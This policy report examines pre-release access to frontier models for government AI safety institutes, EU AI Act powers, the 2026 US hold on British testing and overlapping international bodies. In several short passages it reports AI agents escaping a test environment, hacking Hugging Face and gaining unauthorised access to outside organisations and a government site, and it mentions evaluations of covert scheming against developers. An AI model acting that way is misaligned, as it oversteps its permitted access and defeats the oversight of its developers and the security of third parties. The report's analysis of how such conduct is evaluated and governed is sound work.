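A provider that obstructs an evaluation or ignores a request for information risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million. That would be a strong reason to comply, though a developer might still pay the fine to protect something more valuable.

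The table shows how the law changes each step.

| Step | Voluntary agreement | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a test | Developer can refuse or withdraw | Commission can begin an evaluation if the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate large-scale risks |
| Choosing a model | Developer offers one | Commission chooses, but its power over unreleased models is uncertain |
| Form of access | Both sides negotiate | Commission can specify it |
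| Time allowed | Developer can limit it | Not established |
| Publication | Depends on the agreement and the government | Commission may publicise enforcement measures, but must protect confidential information |
| Bad result | Developer decides what to do | Commission can require changes and, in serious cases, restrict or recall the model |

#### What the Commission has done

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August, so the earlier date is more likely.

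One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and followed two serious incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office wrote to both companies after finding that the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

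It is uncertain whether the Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape while a developer is still testing them. If the Act does not cover a model at that stage, the Commission may be able to demand access to it only after release, by which time the British and American institutes would have finished their tests.

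The Commission is preparing to test models itself. It told reporters in September that it was building secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its evaluations. On 27 November it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks basic questions, such as what evaluators should have access to, for how long, what they may publish and when a developer may remove material from a report. Evidently, the office has the power to evaluate models but has not yet decided how to use it for the most thorough kind of test.

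So far, the EU has obtained advanced models by negotiating. Anthropic offered its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos in late May 2026, but the two sides argued for months about the type and scope of access, and American restrictions complicated the talks. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but did not have access to the newer Mythos 5.1. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* reports that ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission's new powers may have encouraged Anthropic to settle, since the talks ended less than six weeks after those powers took effect, but the Commission credited "constructive engagement".

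More access alone would not let the Commission judge whether a model is safe enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still largely decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices, under which developers would have to disclose their choices but could still decide them freely. This would complement testing, because an institute that finds a dangerous ability could then check whether the developer had missed it or had known about it and judged it acceptable.

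### Why Britain cannot compel developers

Parliament has not given the British institute any legal power over developers. Ministers could create the institute and negotiate agreements without a new law, but they would need one to impose duties on companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe the institute as dependent on the goodwill of the leading developers.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding. Two years later, the institute still had no legal power over the companies.

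A British law would have less force than the EU's. The leading developers are American, and Britain is a much smaller market for them than the EU. Parliament could make pre-release testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might respond by launching there later than elsewhere. The institute would then lose its main advantage, which is examining models before their release. The government also wants other help from these companies, such as the credits for its planned biosecurity laboratory, so ministers have reasons to avoid a confrontation.

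Still, even a modest law could help by requiring developers to tell the institute about a new model a set number of days before release and to explain any refusal to provide it. Developers could still refuse, but ministers and Parliament would know. Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead advise the institute to become less dependent on early access by supporting British testing companies and doing more research on subjects such as how to identify and trace AI agents.

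### Which other members have had early access

Britain and the United States are the only members whose own institutes have clearly tested unreleased models from leading developers. The EU is a borderline case. ENISA could test Anthropic's Mythos 5 before the general public could use it, but only months after Anthropic's approved partners got access. ENISA is also separate from the AI Office, which represents the EU in the network.

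It is unclear whether the other seven members have access to models before release. Some may have private agreements. Their published work does not resolve this, because much of it concerns open-weight models, such as the Japanese institute's evaluation of GLM-5.3. Singapore's digital regulator worked with Anthropic on red-teaming in 2024, but such work does not necessarily involve an unreleased model.

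### Goodwill or compulsion

Voluntary access has been faster than access required by law. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements with the US centre two years before the Commission could enforce its rules on their models. The parties can also revise an agreement without waiting for a legislature, and NIST says the 2026 agreements leave room to respond to rapid changes in AI.

Developers may also be more open with a body that cannot punish them. According to RUSI, they are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company that shows a regulator a weakness may be giving it evidence for a fine. An institute that only gives advice can more easily ask for a model without safeguards and discuss what it finds.

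The deepest access that developers have described publicly is also voluntary, though it goes to private evaluators. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, the evaluators can see model versions saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo, for example, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this.

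But political pressure, including the possibility of regulation, probably helped to produce the access. OpenAI made the announcement after the Hugging Face hack and in the same week that California sued it over its safety practices. OpenAI had also agreed to independent assessments under an accord with the White House. A developer under less pressure might offer less access.

The main objection to voluntary access is that it makes institutes dependent on the companies they test. An institute that publishes an embarrassing finding may receive the next model later, or with fewer days to test it. Even without falsifying anything, its staff might choose tests less likely to embarrass the company or agree to leave a finding out of a public report. Developers' system cards include vulnerabilities that the British institute found, which is some evidence against this. However, the developers wrote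 those cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether the institute also found problems that the companies chose to leave out.

Developers also depend on the institutes to some extent. They benefit when they can say that a respected government institute has tested their models, and the institute may find problems that would be expensive to discover after release. This gives the British institute some bargaining power, but a smaller or less expert institute would have much less.

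A legal minimum combined with voluntary agreements would probably work better than either alone. The law would guarantee institutes notice of new models and basic access to them, while developers could offer weights or embedded access to institutes they trusted. The EU now has such a law. The negotiations over Mythos suggest that developers will still cooperate voluntarily with a government that can compel them, though the American restrictions make it hard to tell how much of the delay Anthropic's reluctance caused.

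Even a law setting a minimum level of access would need someone to define how much is enough. RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it. The network could write a definition without any new legal powers, for example by listing the form of access and number of days that each kind of test requires. A definition would especially help members with little bargaining power, who could ask for the standard terms instead of negotiating their own. RUSI thinks a shared standard would also help developers resist pressure from individual governments. That would matter to every institute outside the United States, because Washington may ask a willing developer not to share a model.

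## The American hold on British model testing in September and October 2026

In September 2026, unnamed officials said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had reviewed them. A report that the White House had dropped the request appeared seventeen days after the first report of it. The request followed two other American restrictions that summer, which had mostly affected customers rather than testers.

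### The restrictions of June

A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the British institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). By then the US commerce secretary had barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had withdrawn both from all its customers.

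Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether this was necessary. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said officials had acted reluctantly after Anthropic failed to cooperate in fixing a jailbreak. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in three phone calls that the problem was not a jailbreak that would let people use the model without its safeguards. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after several weeks but kept the power to withdraw access again. At that point the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos, though it already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

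The second restriction was a request from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the science office. They asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

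A request has less legal force than an export control, but in practice the difference was small. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported in July that developers' lists of early partners would need explicit government approval, though a White House official still called participation "voluntary".

Neither restriction seems to have targeted foreign testers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists vulnerabilities that the British institute found, so the institute's work on that model evidently went ahead. Researchers at Oxford still warned Parliament in July that the country could not rely on access to the most advanced models (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*). By August the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access.

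### The exclusion from Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and described it as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity. Only approved American organisations received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the British institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more partners access at home and abroad (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

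The Financial Times reported the exclusion about a week later. A British government source told the newspaper that national security officials feared a trend in which the institute would no longer see the latest models. Some officials suspected, without confirmation, that Anthropic had acted at the US government's request, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the newspaper's story.

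Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote about this that month to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and trade committee. De Zoete said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He also pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quotes his broader defence that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

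This defence is only partly convincing. By testing Astra, the institute could learn roughly what the best models of the time, including a rival such as Mythos 5.1, could do. But it could not learn whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, because a flaw in one company's safeguards may not exist in another's. De Zoete's letter also did not explain why Anthropic had withheld the model. According to Business Standard, Bloomberg had reported that the company gave the institute no explanation.

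Parliament also had difficulty getting information. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when members would be away. It is unclear whether de Zoete's letter about Mythos was a reply to Byrne's.

### The White House request

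On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Politico's sources, a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter, said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

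The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who had met Trump in New York two days earlier. On that trip he had promoted the institute as a leader in AI safety and Britain as an "honest broker" between countries. The British government neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying that the institute "continues to work closely" with the US government and the developers.

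The American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. A government might reasonably want this, because a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software is a threat to anyone who has not yet fixed them. That week, Australia had disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

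But the argument supports limiting a general release more strongly than it supports excluding one allied government's testers. Approved American organisations already had Mythos 5.1, so giving it to the British institute would probably have added little risk. The institute's tests can also make American systems safer, because developers can fix the vulnerabilities it finds before attackers discover them.

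The official also called the review "our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to Mythos, Fable and Astra unless the US government had finished reviewing each model before the British tests began, and no official seems to have said that it had.

The White House had asked for a delay rather than a ban, so the effect would depend on how long the American review took. Suppose a developer gives the US government a model 30 days before release, the longest period in Trump's June order. If the review takes 20 days, the British institute has 10 days left to test the model. If it takes all 30, the institute gets the model on the day of release, too late to find problems beforehand. Both governments could have the full 30 days if they tested the model at the same time.

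### The reversal

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the White House had changed its mind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. In a speech in London the next day, Narayan said Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. He also credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough.

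Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. This was weak evidence that the dispute was over, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not name the other models, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1.

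He was also cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, because of the conversations the government had had. The settlement therefore seems to rest on those conversations rather than a published agreement. The White House could presumably make the same request again when the next powerful model is ready.

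### What officials confirmed

Much of this account depends on people who did not give their names.

| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The institute did not have Mythos 5.1 before release | De Zoete's letter | Confirmed |
| It tested GPT-6 Astra before release | De Zoete's letter | Confirmed |
| The White House asked both companies to withhold models | Politico's two unnamed sources; an unnamed British official who spoke to Bloomberg | Probable |
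| The request caused the Mythos 5.1 exclusion | LBC presents it as fact; British officials only suspected it | Uncertain |
| Anthropic also withheld Claude Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September | Suggested by ITPro | Uncertain |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph's report; Narayan's remarks about access | Probable |
| The institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October | Narayan | Confirmed |

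The request is reasonably well supported, since officials of both governments described it separately. But neither the companies nor the White House confirmed it, and British ministers never acknowledged that the institute had lost access more widely.

It is less certain that the request explains the exclusion from Mythos 5.1, partly because its date is unclear. Anthropic's statement that it was coordinating access with the US government makes the link plausible. However, OpenAI reportedly received the same request, and it had let the institute test Astra before the model's release that month. The White House may have made the request after those tests or finished reviewing Astra first. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons for caution, having lost weeks of sales in June.

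### Why a request could be enough

An institute needs a foreign company's consent to test its model, but the company's home government can make that consent hard to give. Anthropic had let the British institute test earlier models, and de Zoete described "daily conversation" between the two in September, so there is little sign that the company had become hostile to British testing.

Still, a developer has good reason to do what its own government asks. Officials may use export controls if it refuses, as they did in June, while agreeing mainly risks disappointing a foreign institute that cannot punish it. The White House therefore does not need to issue an order, and an informal request is harder for outsiders to examine or challenge.

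The network had no rule against the American request, since its members have never promised to give one another access to models, or even to refrain from blocking it. Britain and the United States had gone further in an April 2024 agreement, which the AI Security Institute describes as covering joint tests and shared access to models. That agreement did not prevent the request either. It was between the two countries' institutes, and the American institute has no authority over the White House. The two institutes had published a joint assessment of a Chinese model only two months before, so good relations between technical staff were evidently not enough to protect access.

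The episode added to the case for a British law on model access. In November, Byrne's committee, by then the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth*, which identifies the "lack of statutory powers for model access" as one of ten gaps in Britain's approach. Such powers would help more with an unwilling company than with a foreign government that objected, because the developer might then have to break either British or American law. A law that applied only to models on sale in Britain might not have covered Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic had released it only to American organisations.

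### The effect on other members

If de Zoete's account of what Anthropic told him is right, none of the network's nine members outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 when it came out. This may have changed little for most of them, because they had no known early access to lose. The EU was more directly affected, because its cybersecurity agency had Mythos 5 but not 5.1. The European Commission had objected to the June controls, arguing that security was a common problem and the measures should not discriminate against partners.

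As reported, the reversal concerned only Britain, and it is unclear whether any other member received a similar assurance. If none did, Britain now has an advantage that depends on American goodwill. Its institute might hesitate to send findings about an unreleased American model to eight other governments if the White House could respond by closing access again. The institute could more easily share them with Canada through Five Eyes channels.

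Other members also cannot easily check whether the settlement is holding. When an MP asked which developers had given the institute early access to their latest models, Narayan replied in January 2026 that the government did not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament. The best public evidence would be a system card for a new OpenAI or Anthropic model that credited the British institute with pre-release tests. Even that would not show how many days the institute had for testing, or whether the White House had gone first.

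## Overlap with OECD, G7, UN and other international bodies

The other main international bodies working on AI safety collect reports from companies, review research, write standards, record incidents or bring governments together. None of them tests models, so the network had little competition while it was running joint tests. It now mostly writes guidance, which many other organisations already publish.

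### Who does what

In the table, "partly" means that a body does a limited or informal version of the job.

| Body | Tests models | Collects company reports | Assesses the science | Sets standards | Records incidents | Convenes governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | No | Through the OECD | No | Partly | No | Yes |
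| OECD | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | In development (2025) | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| UN scientific panel | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pax Silica | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The network is the only body listed in the testing column, but it published its most recent joint test in July 2025. If it does not run another, the column will list only the work of individual institutes, which would continue without the network.

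### Company reports and incidents

The G7 often starts work on AI that the OECD, which has more members and a permanent staff, then continues. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2025) describes how this happened with the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan launched the process in 2023, during its G7 presidency, and by the end of the year the G7 had adopted principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. By early 2025, another 49 governments had joined a "Friends Group" that supports the code, and the OECD had finished designing a system for companies to report how they follow the code.

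The OECD collects reports that AI companies write about themselves, and an institute could sometimes check them. For example, if a developer reported that its safeguards blocked requests for help with cyberattacks, an institute with access to the model could try to bypass them. Nobody appears to have arranged such checks, although they would make the reports more credible and give the institutes a ready-made list of claims to test.

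A company that has also signed the EU's code of practice must report to the AI Office, and probably has to describe many of the same precautions to both it and the OECD. The EU has a good reason to ask for its own reports, since the AI Office, unlike the OECD, can use them to enforce the law. But a common template would save companies work, and the network would be a sensible place to write one. So far its members have not even agreed on how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be.

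Responsibility for incident reporting is also divided. Kerry and colleagues note that the OECD was developing reporting systems in early 2025. Signatories of the EU code must tell the AI Office about serious incidents. The United States and China have discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other, but it was not yet working in mid-November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

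These systems record incidents after they happen. If an institute finds that an unreleased model can do something dangerous, there is no incident to record, but other governments would still want to know. None of the bodies in the table has a public procedure for passing on such a warning. The network is the natural place for such a procedure because its members do the testing, so this gap is more serious than its lack of an incident database.

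### Scientific assessments

Governments have set up several bodies to assess the science of AI. The first was the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France promoted during their G7 presidencies. They originally imagined it as an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research. It began work in 2020 with 15 members and partnered with the OECD in 2024.

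By then Britain had started the International AI Safety Report, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, judged that the report had achieved a lot quickly, but with a narrow scope, few participants and a short mandate that was nearly over. The UN was already moving towards its own report. The OECD and the network, which had not yet met, were also considering what they might contribute.

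The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and their mandate is to assess evidence without prescribing policy. The panel published its first assessment, a preliminary report, on 1 July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report both summarise existing research without making policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has chaired the safety report and co-chairs the panel. They differ mainly in scope. The safety report, which about 100 experts have worked on, covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, while the panel also covers health, education, the economy, human rights and child safety. Ministers can now read two summaries of the dangers of the most capable models, which must draw on largely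 the same research.

Merging them would save some work, but the safety report might lose its focus if it became one chapter of a much broader document. DSIT promised in 2025 that the UK would provide the safety report's secretariat until governments agreed on a long-term international home. It expected discussions in several forums, including the network, to inform that choice. The UK was still providing the secretariat in 2026.

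The panel also identified an unmet need for the kind of work that the network was founded to do. Its members describe methods of evaluating AI as "underdeveloped" and the institutions that could assess it independently as "embryonic". They found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) summarises a related finding that, without standard independent tests like those for medicines and aircraft, the public depends largely on developers' goodwill for assurance that AI is safe.

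### Standards

International standards for AI come mainly from SC 42, a joint committee of the standards organisations ISO and the IEC, which has members from 59 countries. By early 2025 it had published 21 AI standards and was working on eight more, according to Kerry and colleagues. They also cite a British database of 254 AI-specific standards, finished or in preparation, from all sources.

The network's guidance could easily get lost among so many documents. It has less authority than a formal standard, which a customer can write into a contract. Companies will also be able to use certain standards to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

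But the network can work faster and on narrower subjects. Its members wrote their first joint guidance in about five months. Formal standards often take years, by which time advice about prompting a particular kind of model may be out of date. The network could therefore publish methods while they are new, see which ones evaluators find useful, and pass the most durable to SC 42. Members could submit these through their national standards bodies, so the network would need no new powers.

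Overlapping standards do little harm unless they define the same thing differently. NIST is preparing its own drafts, and European standards bodies are writing further standards at the Commission's request. If one text requires an evaluator to hold back 20% of the test questions and another requires 40%, a company selling in both markets may have to run the test twice.

### Pax Silica

In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. It is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the chips, minerals, energy and other supplies that AI needs. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the State Department's announcement and the declaration's full text, dated 15 November. Six of the ten signatories belong to the network: Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The others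 are India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

The signatories resolved to set up working groups. The State Department lists five proposed groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply chain security
- AI security and resilience

The last of these could overlap with the network, depending on what "security" comes to mean. The declaration is mostly about protecting technology from theft and infrastructure from attack. It covers ports, terminals, communications and energy supplies, but not model evaluation. However, it counts software and knowledge among the sensitive technologies to protect, and officials at the meeting discussed "end-to-end security for superintelligence models" with the president of the security company CrowdStrike, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates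 in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The group might eventually want to know how easily attackers could misuse a model, which institutes test.

The governments also discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, so their plans should become clearer by about May 2027. For now, the group is more likely to deal with the theft of models and attacks on data centres than to run evaluations. These are useful subjects that the network does not cover.

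If Pax Silica started testing models, the network could lose attention and staff time to it. The US government created Pax Silica and has put far more political effort into it than into the network, whose first chair was appointed under the previous administration. By its second summit in June 2026, the initiative had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Its purpose also differs from the network's. At the summit, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through restriction, as The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports.

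Four members of the network did not sign in November: Canada, France, Kenya and the European Commission. Helberg expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report cited in Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Bean notes that critics have faulted Pax Silica for leaving Canada out, and for being unfocused and non-binding. Canada's absence is awkward because it has one of the network's more active institutes and renewed its AI security partnership with Britain a month before the declaration. If testing moved to Pax Silica, Britain would have to work with its two closest partners in separate groups.

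Membership also does not guarantee access to American models. The signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" only in the preamble, and they do not commit to providing it. The declaration would not prevent the White House from renewing its request to keep new models from British testers, which it reportedly dropped about five weeks before Britain signed.

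### Whether the overlap wastes effort

Many people involved in AI governance think there are too many disconnected efforts. The UN panel described existing governance instruments as fragmented. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) puts the number of these instruments at more than 40. Finlay complains that scientific reports on AI safety have been "largely moving in isolation", and her examples include a forthcoming report on AI safety from the Global South.

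The overlap burdens small governments most. If following each of six international bodies took one official 30 working days a year, the total would be 180 days, or most of a working year. The British institute could easily spare the time, but a country with two or three AI specialists would lose a large part of its testing capacity. In July 2026 alone, the network met in Seoul and the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.

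Kerry and colleagues defend the present arrangement and call efforts to consolidate it premature. They argue that AI changes too quickly, and raises too many different problems, for a single body to manage. In their view, like-minded countries can cooperate more closely in small groups, while bureaucracy and great-power rivalry might stall a central organisation. They accept that some efforts will duplicate others, but see this as a strength because another body can take over if one fails, and governments can learn from several approaches at once. Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body and can route data around a broken connection.

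The network's own history partly supports them, since nine members ran the two larger joint tests of 2025 without the United States. Speed is another point in their favour. The Hiroshima Process, the Bletchley summit and the first institutes all appeared within about a year of ChatGPT's release, while the UN panel published its first assessment more than three and a half years after it.

But having many bodies does not help if they all depend on the same few companies. The White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 threatened access to both companies' new models, which no one else could supply. Another forum would not have changed this. Duplication would be much more useful if it meant that an institute in a second country had a secure right to test the same models.

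The argument about learning from several approaches has a similar weakness, because governments can learn from an approach only if somebody measures its results. The UN panel found that existing frameworks rarely measure their real-world effect. The same is true of the network, since there is little public evidence of who uses its work.

Finlay prefers a comparison with aviation. Governments created the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules with a single framework, and she says this contributed to the large fall in accident rates. Better aircraft must also explain much of that fall. Still, aviation and the internet both rely on shared rules. An airline knows which rules apply when its plane crosses a border, and computers on different networks can exchange data because they use the same protocols. AI testing lacks such rules, so an institute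 in Tokyo has no agreed basis for relying on a test done in London.

The number of bodies probably matters less than whether they can use one another's work. Kerry and colleagues list mutual recognition between institutes as one of the things international cooperation needs, and the network could provide this without merging with another body. The case for consolidation is stronger in scientific assessment, where the same small group of experts may have to write and review several reports a year.

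Governments have so far shown little interest in central control. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN secretary-general proposed a new UN body to coordinate AI standards, but member states did not take it up. They also declined to create a fund for AI development that the UN Secretariat would manage. More modest options remain, such as basing the network's staff at the OECD.

### Sending institutes' findings to the UN panel

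Finlay, who helped lead a session on safe AI at the Geneva meeting in July, hopes that linking the institutes with the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would let them define what to measure, and how, with more input from around the world. The panel reviews evidence but does not test models, while the institutes produce evidence that few governments outside the network see. It is unclear whether the governments in Geneva took up the idea. The next opportunity is the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, which the panel's next annual report will inform, according to its *Preliminary Report*.

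The panel's scientists can already read the network's published joint tests and guidance, so a formal link would add little unless the institutes also explained their unpublished methods or ran tests to fill gaps in the panel's evidence. Languages would be a good place to start, because the panel is concerned that AI performs unevenly across them and the network has twice tested models in nine or more. The panel could suggest languages that the institutes have missed, and its members might help find people to check the models' answers.

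Institutes would find it much harder to share confidential results with the panel. It includes two experts from China and one from Russia. Although they serve as individuals, the American and British governments would be very unlikely to send the panel details of how to bypass an unreleased model's safeguards. Institutes could instead send general findings, such as the share of tested models with a particular weakness, once developers had fixed it. These would be less informative but still better than relying on developers' own reports. The Next Web reports that the panel found developers still run many safety assessments themselves.

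The US government opposes global AI governance at the UN and might object even to that, so the network is unlikely to make a joint submission with American support. The other members could contribute separately or as a group of nine, as they did with the research agenda on synthetic content.

### The network's narrow membership

A link with the UN would partly answer the concern that the network represents too few countries. The network has ten members, only one of them African, while all 193 UN member states can take part in the Global Dialogue. Of the 40 experts on the UN panel, 22 come from countries outside both the network and the EU, and eight come from Africa.

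China is the most important country outside the network. It signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit in 2023 but not the one in Seoul in 2024, and it has since set up a safety network of its own universities and research institutes. The American, British and Japanese institutes have all tested Chinese open-weight models. They can do that without China's help, but they cannot see Chinese models before release or warn a Chinese laboratory through the network.

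The United States has begun to discuss AI testing directly with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two governments would use talks in Shenzhen to look for ways to share methods of testing advanced AI, according to VOA. If they succeed, an important exchange about evaluation will take place outside the network, and the other nine members may not hear the details.

Expanding the network would have drawbacks. Kerry and colleagues argue that broader groups have less common ground, and this applies particularly to secret findings, which the ten existing members already hesitate to share. Most countries also could not yet test a leading model themselves. They first need understandable results, training and free software, which the network could offer without admitting them. But outsiders would then have no say in which risks and languages the institutes test. Membership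 alone would not be enough to give them one, since Kenya had little control over the multilingual exercise even as a member.

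## Proposals for a secretariat or a charter

Kenya's experience suggests that a seat in the network gives a member little influence unless rules give it a say. Before the network first met, analysts had proposed several such rules, along with a secretariat, or small permanent staff. The members do not appear to have adopted any of these proposals, although Britain, as coordinator, does some of what a secretariat would do. A secretariat could preserve the network's records and keep its projects going when a government changed, but it could not make a member share a dangerous finding. For that, the members would need at least a charter, a founding document that sets out their duties even if it is not legally binding.

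### Tiers and a small secretariat

Adan and colleagues published the most detailed design, in November 2024. They saw the network as a gathering of separate bodies rather than a body in its own right, and thought that a more formal structure would make members feel more responsible for it. They proposed three tiers:

- Core members: countries with an established institute. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the network shares. In return they would host meetings and maintain strong cybersecurity.
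- Associate members: countries whose governments are only starting to work on AI safety. They would join working groups, use some shared resources and follow decisions without voting.
- Observers: other governments, international organisations, universities and companies, which would contribute expertise to particular projects.

The associate tier could also accommodate a country, such as China, with advanced AI work but weak cybersecurity or poor relations with the core members. If the network would not accept China's government even as an associate, it could admit individual Chinese bodies, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, as observers. Companies could only be observers, and the network could require them to keep the safety commitments that developers made at the White House and in Seoul.

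A strict test for core membership might have made Kenya and Australia non-voting associates of a network they were helping to found, because, according to CSIS, neither had clearly stated in 2024 whether it would set up an institute. But the tiers would help a country like Germany, which could join as an associate now and become a core member once its new institute is running.

The countries with the most developed institutes would hold permanent posts in the secretariat. Adan and colleagues expected these to be Britain and the United States. One to three other core members would join them in rotation. If the other eight founders took one-year terms, each would serve once every eight years with one rotating place, or about once every three years with three.

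Staff on loan from national institutes may not be neutral. NIST wrote in February 2026 that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. An official on loan from the centre would be unlikely to set this aim aside while working for all ten members. The proposal by Adan and colleagues would reduce this risk by limiting the secretariat to practical support for technical cooperation, so that it would not become a centre of power.

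### Votes in proportion to contributions

CSIS, whose report Microsoft funded, focused on leadership. It described the network's existing method as consensus, or letting members opt in to each project. Consensus creates goodwill but makes it hard to act, while a leader serving a short term may put their own country's interests first. CSIS therefore recommended eventually giving more say to members who contribute more time, money and expertise. It expected this to put Britain and the United States in charge.

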